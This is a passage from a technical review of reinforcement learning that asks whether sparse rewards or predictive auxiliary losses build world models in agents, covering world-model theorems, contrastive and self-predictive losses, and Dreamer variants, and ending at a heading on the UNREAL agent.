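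Before the first reward, any variation in $V$ comes from its random starting values and fades with training. In Lyle and Rowland's equation for a value table with no reward, each pattern of values fades at a rate $1 - \gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the pattern with the same value on every square ($\lambda = 1$) fades at 0.05, while a pattern with $\lambda = 0.9$ fades almost three times as fast, at 0.145. $V$ therefore becomes nearly constant across squares, and bootstrapped targets carry no information when $V$ is constant. Several value tables with different random starts can together preserve more patterns, one for each table.

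Bootstrapping also affects the features a network learns when there is a reward. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that, for most transition structures, temporal-difference learning leads to different features from training on full returns, even though the reward is the same. An experiment that finds knowledge of the environment in a reward-trained agent has to account for this, because some of that knowledge may have come from the bootstrapped value targets.

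### A solvable model of all-or-nothing reward

Patel, Lee and colleagues built the RL perceptron to study policy learning mathematically. It shows how a shortage of successes slows learning. The agent, called the student, is a single layer of weights. At each of $T$ steps, it receives a random list of numbers and chooses left or right. A hidden teacher with fixed weights defines the right choice. The student gets a reward and updates its weights only if all $T$ choices are right.

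Let $P$ be the chance of getting one choice right, which is 1/2 at the start. With $T = 12$, a new student succeeds in one episode out of 4,096, so the reward carries about 0.003 bits. For very large inputs, the student's alignment $R$ with the teacher grows at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(1 + \frac{R}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)P^{\,T-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is training time, $\eta$ is the step size and $Q$ measures the size of the student's weights. The factor $P^{T-1}$ is there because a right choice earns nothing unless the other $T-1$ are right as well. It starts at 1/2,048, and each extra step in the episode halves it. By the time $P$ reaches 0.9, it is 0.31, more than 600 times larger. The student therefore makes almost no progress for a long time and then improves suddenly. Simulations with 900 inputs closely matched the theory. A perceptron that learns from the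 right choices directly has no such plateau.

Partial credit could make a reward carry more information. According to *sft v rl*, a right-or-wrong signal at every step could carry up to $T$ bits over an episode of $T$ steps. Ord mentions a reward with 32 bits of precision, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Patel and colleagues found that when they rewarded students for getting only some of 13 choices right, learning started faster but ended at a lower accuracy, because the reward reinforced some wrong choices. Penalising failure also shortened the plateau, but a large penalty could leave the student stuck with a poor policy.

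The same trade-off appeared in Bossfight. Agents with four lives learned faster at first, but agents with one life did better in the end. The weights for the top third of the screen served to locate the boss, those for the middle to dodge projectiles, and those for the bottom to avoid asteroids. So a reward of at most 1 bit per episode was enough, over many episodes, to find which of 6,720 inputs mattered. This counts against the strongest version of the weak-gradients claim. But it isn't evidence that the network learned a transition function, because the network maps pixels straight to left or right. The theoretical model can't provide that evidence either, since the student's choices don't affect what it sees next.

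### Few bits, but aimed at the task

These bit counts don't reflect that some bits are more useful than others to an agent with a task. The best route through the maze has 14 moves with four options each, so it takes at most 28 bits to write down, compared with 1,040 for the map. A predictive loss trains the agent on every part of the maze it visits, including parts it will never need again, while the reward depends only on reaching the goal.

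*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for language models. Whatever contributes to success in the model's attempts correlates with the reward, so its effect builds up over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant details cancel out. Worked solutions don't mark which tokens matter, so a model that learns by imitating them has to store useful and useless information alike.

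One experiment let training adjust only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes (208 bits), in a model with 7 billion weights. On grade-school maths problems, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitation raised it to 83%. Since such a small change was enough here, it is not surprising that reinforcement learning works so quickly on language models.

Dense feedback still helps when it is aimed at the same task. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher model with rewards. They then trained a student model with very few adjustable weights, using the teacher's feedback on each token the student generated. On maths problems, the student got on average 10% more reward than one trained directly on rewards for the same number of steps.

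The defence of reward also depends on starting with a capable model. The model with 13 adjustable numbers already knew English and arithmetic, and 208 bits would not have taught it either. An agent that starts from random weights has to learn everything in training, including how to interpret images, and reward provides too few bits for that, even if those bits are the better ones. This fits the enormous amounts of play that agents have needed to learn simple Atari games from scratch. Ord suspects that the shortage limits breadth more than depth. He points out that DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

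The number of bits in a reward limits what an agent can find out about unknown facts, but not how much it can work out from facts it already has. AlphaZero is therefore only an apparent counterexample. It started from random weights and learned from a reward that came only at the end of each game, but it had the rules, whereas the maze agent has to find out where the walls are. Finzi and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory, because the rules of Go are short and it used no human games, so by the standard measures of information its large network learned next to nothing. They argue that computation can create structure that is new to an observer with limited computing power.

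An agent in a maze finds the walls by bumping into them, whether or not it has a predictive loss. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) argues that an agent's data efficiency depends on what information it seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. Before its first reward, an agent trained on reward alone sees as much of the maze as one that also predicts its next square, but very little in its training makes it retain what it saw.

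## Theorems that say competent agents must contain a world model

An agent that can reach any square of the maze on request must have retained a lot of what it saw there, whatever losses trained it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this intuition. If an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. This counts against the claim that reward does not select for world models, but it leaves open which loss builds them.

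### The theorem

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the current one exactly. An action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other. The textbook maze qualifies if we count the restart after each episode as a move from the goal back to the start.

In this setup, the agent receives a goal rather than a reward. A goal might be to reach a certain state in the next step, or to reach it eventually. Several goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. A composite goal joins sequences with "or", as when a maintenance robot must either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action.

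The theorem measures competence against the best possible policy. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every composite goal of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\text{success})$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, it must succeed at least 80% as often as the best policy would. Richens and colleagues call this a regret bound. For any such agent with $n > 1$, they show how to compute estimates $\hat P$ from its policy that satisfy

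$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose one square of the maze is icy, so that moving right from it works 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. For a perfect agent at depth 101, the error in the estimate of that probability is at most 0.065. For an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the error is at most 0.20. If the second agent keeps the same $\delta$ up to depth 10,001, the limit falls to 0.02. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on very long goals.

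Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error limit at depth 101 is about 0.0045 for a perfect agent, over four times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. The error is zero when a transition always or never happens, so in the original maze, which has no ice, any agent with $\delta < 1$ and enough depth for a single test of each move is enough to recover the whole map.

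### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. On the icy square, the agent has to try moving right ten times, walking back to the square between tries. If it starts with the action "up", it must succeed at most $k$ times, and if it starts with "down", it must succeed more than $k$ times.

There is no time limit, and the agent can always get back to the square, so its best chance in each case depends only on the ice. With a true probability of 0.7, the chances are:

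| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | down |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | down |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | up |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | up |

We ask the agent for its first action at each $k$, starting from zero. A perfect agent switches from "down" to "up" at $k = 7$, so the estimate is $(7 - \tfrac12)/10 = 0.65$. With 100 tries, it switches at 70, which gives 0.695. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may pick the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

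A goal with ten tries has depth 21, because each try counts as two sub-goals and the first action counts as one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the full transition function. The procedure doesn't require access to the network's weights, and the agent only has to be competent at these test goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the extraction procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's worst-case guarantee was useless for them, but the extraction still worked. However, each agent planned with an explicit transition model it had learned from random wandering, so the experiment provides no evidence that training on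 reward produces a model to extract.

### Agents that look one step ahead, act at random or see nothing

An agent that cares only about its next state does not need a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action". It has to know which action gives the best chance of reaching those states, but not what that chance is. If all actions in a state had identical effects, every choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of any single transition probability. At most, the choices reveal how the actions rank, which is not enough to simulate several moves ahead.

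*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that randomise. This version requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between "up" and "down" picks the better option half the time. It therefore succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, though its choices contain no information about the ice. Below one half, the error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the guarantee is weaker. For the icy square at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.4$, the error is at most 0.17, compared with 0.08 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

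Cifuentes also shows that a non-random agent doesn't need to be as general as the original proof required. Choices between two simple sequences, such as a run of successes and a run of failures, are enough, and the number of these test goals grows only in proportion to $n$.

The extension to partial observability is stranger, because it covers even an agent that receives the same observation in every state. Such an agent can wander at random until it has tried the icy square ten times, without knowing that it has done so. Only the first choice, between "up" and "down", requires knowledge. The result depends on the goals referring to the true states and having no deadline. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, this agent can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities.

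The blind agent is a useful extreme case because its observations never vary, so it could not learn anything about the ice from a predictive loss. It could learn about the ice only from feedback on whether it had reached its goals, so its entire model would have to come from reward.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) handles partial observability by using goals about observations. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a certain observation. If it does well on average, its memory must distinguish between histories that require opposite bets, at least where the right bet is clear. Even perfect bets may not reveal the probabilities, since "yes" is the right bet at both 0.6 and 0.9. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery, and varying the lottery's chance of winning. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn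 Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) instead recovers a model of the observations by using resets to test the agent repeatedly from the same history.

### Selecting for a world model and supplying it

These theorems apply to competent agents however they became competent. Two agents might choose the same action for every goal even though one learned only from success and failure and the other plans with a transition function it learned by self-prediction. The extraction procedure would give the same result for both, so we can't use it to determine which loss the knowledge came from.

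A loss supplies a world model if its weight updates put the information into the network. Training selects for a world model if networks that have one score better and training favours better scores. Reward can select for a world model that a predictive loss supplies. To find out what a loss supplied, we have to look at what information went into it and which weights it could change. We can test whether reward selects for a model by comparing how much reward the agent earns with and without the model.

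The theorem of Richens and colleagues refutes the no-selection claim for agents that have to meet many long goals, because an agent without an accurate model must do badly at some of them. It doesn't address the weak-gradients claim. An agent whose successes are too rare to learn from can stay incompetent, and the theorem has no implications for incompetent agents. Richens and colleagues write that their result reveals a mechanism by which world models could emerge in training, since agents need one to do well across many tasks. That need explains why training would favour a world model, but a mechanism also requires a learning signal that can build it.

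The theorem makes the shortage of information in rewards more serious, because an agent that is competent at every goal in the maze must contain a full map of it, which takes up to 1,040 bits. Success-or-failure rewards provide at most 1 bit per episode, apart from what bootstrapping and the record of visited squares can add. If an agent becomes broadly competent after only a few episodes, something besides reward probably supplied much of its model.

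### From many goals to one sparse reward

The textbook maze agent has only one goal and no input for any other, so the extraction procedure can't start. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They imagine an observer who knows the reward but considers all transition probabilities equally likely. If the environment has $N$ states and $m$ actions, learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer exactly $N \log_2 m$ bits. In almost every such environment, each state has a single best action, and identifying it takes $\log_2 m$ bits.

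For 47 squares and four moves, that is 94 bits, less than a tenth of the full map. The comparison is rough, because a maze with walls is not a typical random environment and often has several equally good moves. The number is the same for sparse and dense rewards, as long as the reward differs between at least two states. But these bits only record which move is best from each square, not where each move leads, so the agent can't use them to plan a new route if someone moves the goal.

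Most agents are competent at more than one goal but not at every goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that competence at a narrower set of tasks implies a partial world model, which covers the actions those tasks involve. *World Models in Pieces* argues that no agent can be equally reliable at every goal in a complex environment, and proposes testing which parts of the environment an agent understands. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A single reward therefore selects at most for the knowledge that affects that reward. Value-equivalent models are based on the same idea.

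An agent with sparse reward can still have many goals. A designer could choose a new goal for each episode, show it to the agent, and give +1 only for reaching it. If the agent became competent at enough goals of the right kind, the theorem would apply despite the sparse reward. Changing the environment instead of the goal can have a similar effect. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

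### Whether the agent uses the model

The conference version of the 2025 paper has a different title, *General agents need world models*. "Contain" describes the result better than "need", because the theorem shows that information about transitions is implicit in the policy, not that the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues state this limitation.

An agent can pass the test without being a mesa-optimizer. In the maze without ice, the answers to fewer than 9,000 yes-or-no questions about where each move leads are enough to recover the map. An agent could store those answers in advance, along with a route to each square, and pass the test perfectly. This lookup table would contain the whole map in an awkward form, but the agent would never predict an outcome or compare two plans.

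Larger environments make such tables impractical. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* argues that limited memory rules out storing a response for every situation. A broadly competent network probably has to compute its answers from something more compact. That could be a transition function it searches with, but it could also be a set of learned shortcuts that happen to give the right answers.

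The extraction procedure can also miss a model that the agent uses. An agent with an accurate transition function but a bad planner may choose poorly, and its choices then give poor estimates of that function. A probe trained on the agent's activations might still find it. To show that a network uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the internal representation and check whether the actions change to match, as they have done with plans inside an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

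## What each predictive loss makes a representation contain

The theorems about competent agents do not establish which loss puts knowledge of the environment into a network. Predictive losses are the usual candidates, but they differ in what information the encoder must keep to achieve a low loss. In the camera version of the maze, one loss may require the encoder to record the colour of every floor tile, while another can reach zero even if the encoder ignores the image.

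### Redrawing the picture

A reconstruction loss trains a decoder to redraw the observation $x_t$ from the latent state $z_t$:

$$L_{\text{recon}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t)$$

If the decoder models each pixel as a predicted value plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance, minimising the reconstruction loss is the same as minimising the squared error over all pixels. The latent state then has to contain whatever changes from picture to picture, and things that affect more pixels count for more. If a maze has a key that covers 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 picture, a reconstruction that leaves it out gets only about 0.1% of the pixels wrong. An encoder with limited capacity will drop the key before it drops a larger shadow that moves across the floor, even if the key opens the only door.

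If the latent state is big enough, the encoder can copy the picture into it. The loss is then zero, but a probe can read the agent's square from the latent state no more easily than from the pixels, so by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg the network has learned nothing. Designers avoid this by keeping the latent state small. A very powerful decoder causes the opposite problem. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) point out that models that can generate every detail of an image often ignore the context they are supposed to use. They also note that an image may contain thousands of bits, while a label for one of 1,024 categories contains 10.

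When an observation shows everything relevant, a latent state from which it can be perfectly reconstructed is enough for control. Ni and colleagues prove that this latent state determines the next observation and the expected reward for each action. A transition function on latent states therefore exists, but training the decoder does not produce it. Ha and Schmidhuber had to train a separate network to learn one for their car-racing agent.

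The guarantee fails if the picture shows only part of the maze. An agent that has just turned away from the key can redraw the wall in front of it perfectly without remembering the key. Predicting the next picture is harder, because the agent might turn back. The latent state has to include the key if the agent can use that state to predict the next picture after any history and any move, and can update it from each new picture.

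### Picking the true successor among decoys

Contrastive prediction replaces drawing with a multiple-choice test. Van den Oord and colleagues summarise the past in a vector $c_t$ and encode $N$ candidate observations. One of them really came $k$ steps later, and the others are decoys drawn at random. Each candidate $x_j$, with latent state $z_j$, gets a score:

$$f(x_j, c_t) = \exp(z_j^\top W_k\, c_t)$$

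where $W_k$ is a learned matrix. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x_{t+k}, c_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j, c_t)}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true successor. An encoder that has collapsed to a constant gives every candidate the same score, so with 8 candidates this probability is 1/8 and the loss is 3 bits, no better than guessing.

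The best possible contrastive score is proportional to $p(x_{t+k} \mid c_t)/p(x_{t+k})$, which measures how much more likely the past $c_t$ makes the observation $x_{t+k}$. Noise that is equally likely after any past cancels out of this ratio, so the encoder can drop it. The encoder has to keep whatever links the past to the future and separates the true future observation from the negative samples.

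The choice of decoys therefore matters. If every episode had its own floor colour and all decoys came from other episodes, the encoder could pass the test by encoding the colour and ignoring where the agent is. Van den Oord and colleagues found something similar in speech. They trained on recordings from 251 speakers, then used a linear probe to identify which of 41 speech sounds was spoken. The probe was right 57.3% of the time when the decoys came only from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 65.2% when they came from the same recording, where recognising the voice doesn't help.

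How far ahead the model predicts matters even more. When the model predicted up to 20 milliseconds ahead, the probe scored 28.5%, barely above the 27.6% for an untrained network. When it predicted up to 120 milliseconds ahead, the probe scored 64.6%. Neighbouring moments of sound are so alike that a model can predict the very near future without learning anything about speech, and the same is probably true of video frames.

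People often describe InfoNCE as maximising mutual information, because $\log N - L_{\text{NCE}}$ is a lower bound on the information that the past carries about the future. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) notes that this estimate can never exceed $\log N$. With 8 candidates the limit is 3 bits, while identifying one of the maze's 47 squares takes 5.6 bits. The limit doesn't apply to the features, because the best scores are the same for any $N$. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) corrected the estimate and found that the features were no more useful for later tasks. It concludes that the benefit comes from learning the ratios rather than from measuring information accurately.

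For an agent, it also matters whether the prediction takes the chosen move into account. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, compare two quantities that contrastive losses try to maximise:

$$I(z_{t+1};\, z_t, a_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(z_{t+k};\, z_t)$$

A latent state that maximises the version of the predictive objective that includes the agent's action provably contains enough information to learn the best policy for any reward that depends on the state. The proof assumes perfect training on data that covers every state. The latent state can discard independent noise, but it must keep everything predictable, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

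A predictive loss that doesn't take the agent's action into account can fail badly. In one counterexample, an environment has four states and the agent chooses between two actions at random. Two of the states lead to the same pair of next states, but the agent needs opposite actions to reach the rewarded one. Averaged over actions, the two states have identical futures, so the encoder can merge them without increasing the loss. An agent that plans with the merged states gets a return of 0.5 instead of 1.

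### Self-prediction and collapse

A constant encoder can bring the self-prediction loss $\lVert f(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{SG}[z_{t+1}] \rVert^2$ to zero, because the loss uses neither pixel reconstruction nor negative examples. The contents of the latent state therefore depend on how training proceeds from a random initialization.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple case without separate moves. As before, each row of $\Phi$ is the latent state for one square, and $P$ is the table of transition probabilities under the current policy. A matrix $M$ predicts the next latent state from the current one. If the agent visits all squares equally often, the average prediction errors are

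$$E = \Phi M - P\Phi$$

Without a stop-gradient, the encoder can lower the loss by shrinking. Halving every latent state cuts the loss to a quarter, so gradient descent keeps shrinking the features as long as there is any error. With a stop-gradient, the encoder changes only to improve its side of the prediction:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -E M^\top$$

Now suppose $M$ is always the best predictor for the current features. Its errors are then uncorrelated with those features ($\Phi^\top E = 0$), because any leftover correlation would allow a better prediction. It follows that

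$$\Phi^\top \frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\Phi^\top E M^\top = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\Phi^\top \Phi\right) = 0$$

Each column of $\Phi$ holds one feature's value at every square. The equation means that the columns keep their lengths and the angles between them. They can rotate together, but two features that start out different can't become the same.

This proof needs a stop-gradient, a predictor that adapts faster than the encoder, and very small training steps. In small random environments, Tang and colleagues found that removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made two features begin to align. Large training steps also caused partial collapse. Real agents only roughly meet the condition on the predictor, since the predictor is usually a small network that can learn faster than the large encoder it sits on.

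Many agents also take their targets from a second copy of the encoder that changes slowly. After each training step, its weights $\phi$ move a little towards the main encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\phi + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.99$ on Atari games in *BYOL-Explore* (2022). They explain that the copy starts with random weights, so the agent first learns to predict random features of future pictures. To do this, the encoder has to pick up information that helps predict the future. This information slowly passes into the copy, which then provides better targets. When they froze the copy at its random initial weights, the agent did much worse, so random targets alone do not explain the benefit.

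The theory applies equally to a plain stop-gradient and a slow copy, but the two behaved differently in sparse-reward gridworlds. Ni and colleagues measured feature rank in agents with 128-dimensional latent states. The slow copy preserved rank, while rank fell with a plain stop-gradient and fell further with no stop-gradient. It also fell in an agent with no predictive loss.

Another solution is to penalize collapse. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025), in *Simple, Good, Fast*, add one penalty when a feature varies too little across a batch of observations and another when features are correlated. A constant encoder then has a high loss. The penalties alone aren't enough, though. When the researchers removed the prediction term and kept both penalties, scores dropped in most of the five Atari games they tested.

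### What the features describe

Avoiding collapse does not settle which features the encoder learns. Tang and colleagues answer this for the case where $P$ is symmetric, meaning that the agent is as likely to go from one square to another as to go back. They also assume that the features start at length 1 and at right angles. Training then never decreases

$$F(\Phi) = \mathrm{Trace}\left[(\Phi^\top P\, \Phi)^\top (\Phi^\top P\, \Phi)\right]$$

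$F$ is largest when the $k$ features span the $k$ eigenvectors of $P$ whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values over the squares. Replacing each square's value with the average value one step later from that square multiplies the whole pattern by a single factor, the eigenvalue.

Take a corridor of four squares and an agent that picks among the maze's four moves at random. Up and down always hit a wall, as do left and right at the ends, so

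$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Eigenvalue | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

For a set of eigenvectors, $F$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With two features, the top two rows give the highest value, $1 + 0.73 = 1.73$. The pattern with eigenvalue 0.85 falls steadily from left to right, so its value identifies the agent's square. Pairing the constant with the pattern for 0.50 gives only 1.25, and squares 1 and 4 would then have the same features, as would squares 2 and 3. Because all the eigenvalues are positive, training reaches 1.73 from almost any starting point.

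With only one feature, training gives that feature the same value on every square. The feature keeps its length, as the theorem requires, but is useless. *R2R2* (2026) notes that every transition matrix has the eigenvalue 1, so this is not limited to corridors. The proof against collapse shows that features can't become equal to each other, but one of them can still become constant across squares.

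In a larger maze, the biggest positive eigenvalues belong to patterns that change slowly as the agent wanders, such as which end of the maze it is in. Without reward, these patterns fade from a value table, but self-prediction keeps them at full strength. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a predictive loss to help before the first reward.

It is also the stage that best fits the assumptions. A randomly wandering agent has a symmetric $P$ if we ignore restarts, but an agent that has learned to head for the goal does not. Tang and colleagues give an example where self-prediction then barely improves:

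$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

States 1 and 2 have the same possible futures, while the agent reaches states 2 and 3 from the same places. One set of features cannot capture both similarities well. Adding a second set that predicts backwards in time solves the problem in this example. In a full-size agent tested on 30 navigation and memory tasks, adding backward prediction helped on some tasks and hurt on others, with no clear gain overall.

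Even when $P$ is symmetric, training may not progress steadily towards the top eigenvectors. For example, if an agent switches between two states on 90% of steps, the eigenvalues of $P$ are 1 and −0.8. With one feature, training can get stuck at a mixture of the two eigenvectors where the best predictor is zero, because the encoder's update is multiplied by the predictor and so is also zero.

This simple version also merges states in the way Rakelly and colleagues warn about, because $P$ averages over the agent's moves. Two states with identical rows in $P$ have the same value in every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. An agent can tell such states apart only if its predictor takes the move as input, as it does in most self-predictive agents.

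### When self-prediction is enough for control

Ni and colleagues show that self-prediction is enough for optimal control if the latent state also predicts reward. For every history $h$ and move $a$, two conditions must hold:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a] = R_z(z, a), \qquad p(z' \mid h, a) = P_z(z' \mid z, a)$$

Here $R_z$ and $P_z$ depend only on the latent state $z$ and the move. If two histories lead to the same latent state, the conditions imply that after either history, each move has the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each next latent state. This also holds at every later step, so both histories have the same optimal values, and the agent can treat them alike and still act optimally.

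Neither reward prediction nor self-prediction is enough alone. A constant encoder satisfies self-prediction. Suppose the corridor's only reward comes from moving right out of square 4. Reward prediction then requires the latent state to distinguish square 4 from the others, but squares 1, 2 and 3 could be merged. Adding self-prediction means square 3 must differ from squares 1 and 2, because one move from square 3 leads to square 4. Square 2 must then differ from square 1, because one move from square 2 leads to square 3. With both conditions, a single reward is enough to make the latent state distinguish every square, though it can still ignore the floor colour.

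But this only works once the agent has found the reward. Before that, every reward in its data is zero, and a constant encoder satisfies both conditions. During this long early stretch of a sparse-reward task, only the stop-gradient, the slow targets or the penalties on collapse protect the representation.

Agents do not necessarily need a separate reward predictor. If the latent state predicts its own future and the agent's values are optimal, the expected reward follows from the difference between successive values:

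$$R_z(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]$$

Observation prediction requires at least as much detail in the latent state as self-prediction with reward, which requires at least as much as optimal values. A latent state can be detailed enough for optimal values but too coarse to predict its own future, so a reward-trained agent may reach optimal values without learning a latent state that supports a transition function.

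When an action's outcome is random, the squared-error loss trains the predictor to output an average of the possible next latent states. On the icy square, where moving right works 70% of the time, that average is 70% of the next square's latent state plus 30% of the current one's, which may not correspond to any real situation. Predicting a full probability distribution avoids this problem.

### Dreamer without pictures

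Two agents from 2026 are modified versions of Dreamer, built to test whether latent prediction can replace reconstruction. Dreamer learns an explicit world model and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Its original world model learns to reconstruct each image and to predict reward and whether the episode continues. Two more loss terms keep its prediction of the latent state close to the state it computes after receiving the image.

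Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, remove the reconstruction loss. Their encoder turns each picture into a vector $u_t$, and the world model learns to produce a prediction $\hat u_{t+1}$ that points in the same direction as the next one:

$$L_{\text{CDP}} = -\sum_t \cos\big(\mathrm{SG}[u_{t+1}],\, \hat u_{t+1}\big)$$

They follow the theory of Tang and colleagues and give the predictor a higher learning rate instead of using a slow target network.

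The test was Crafter, a simplified, sparse-reward version of Minecraft in which an agent can unlock achievements. The score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Each agent had a million steps.

| Agent | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 |
| Dreamer | 14.5 |
| Dreamer-CDP, no gradient from reward prediction | 12.7 |
| MuDreamer (predicts actions and values) | 7.3 |
| Dreamer-CDP, no terms aligning forecasts with latent states | 6.3 |
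| DreamerPro (matches altered views of each picture) | 4.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP, no latent-prediction loss | 3.2 |

The difference between Dreamer-CDP and Dreamer could be chance ($p = 0.10$), and Dreamer collected more reward on average (11.7 against 9.8). So latent prediction roughly matched reconstruction here but did not clearly beat it. The version that scored 3.2 still learned to predict rewards and forecast its latent state, so these losses alone produced little of use. Blocking the gradient from reward prediction lowered the score much less. These results support the predictive-construction claim for an explicit world model, although the score measures behaviour, not the accuracy of the model's predictions.

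Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, introduce NE-Dreamer, which guards against collapse differently. A transformer reads the history and predicts the encoder's output for the next picture. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch, between feature $i$ of the prediction and feature $j$ of the true output. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NE}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

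Each feature should match its own prediction and be unrelated to the others. A constant feature correlates with nothing, so it can't make the first sum zero.

Bredis and colleagues tested NE-Dreamer on four DeepMind Lab tasks, in which an agent sees a 3D world from its own viewpoint and must remember what it saw in other rooms. With 50 million steps and networks of equal size, NE-Dreamer beat Dreamer and two other versions without reconstruction on all four. On 20 standard tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, it performed about as well as Dreamer.

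Removing the transformer made performance collapse on all four memory tasks. Keeping the transformer but training it to match the current picture's features instead of the next one's removed nearly all the gain. The gain therefore depended on predicting the next picture's features, not just on dropping the decoder.

Bredis and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained a new decoder on each to see what the latent states contained. In the example frames, NE-Dreamer's latent states kept the relevant objects over time, while Dreamer's sometimes lost them even though the scene had not changed. This is consistent with the point that reconstructing the current view does not require memory, but a few frames are weak evidence of how often Dreamer loses objects. The tasks depended more on long-term structure than on fine visual detail, and Bredis and colleagues leave open whether latent prediction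 can match reconstruction where detail matters.

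## Experiments that add auxiliary tasks to a reward-trained agent

Unlike Dreamer-CDP and NE-Dreamer, many agents have no explicit world model. Researchers usually test an auxiliary loss on such agents by adding it to the encoder of one that already learns from reward, leaving the reward unchanged, and comparing scores. Scores often go up, sometimes by a lot, and these results are the main practical argument for auxiliary losses. But the best-known example, UNREAL, is weaker evidence for predictive losses than it seems, because most of what it added was more reinforcement learning.

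### The UNREAL agent

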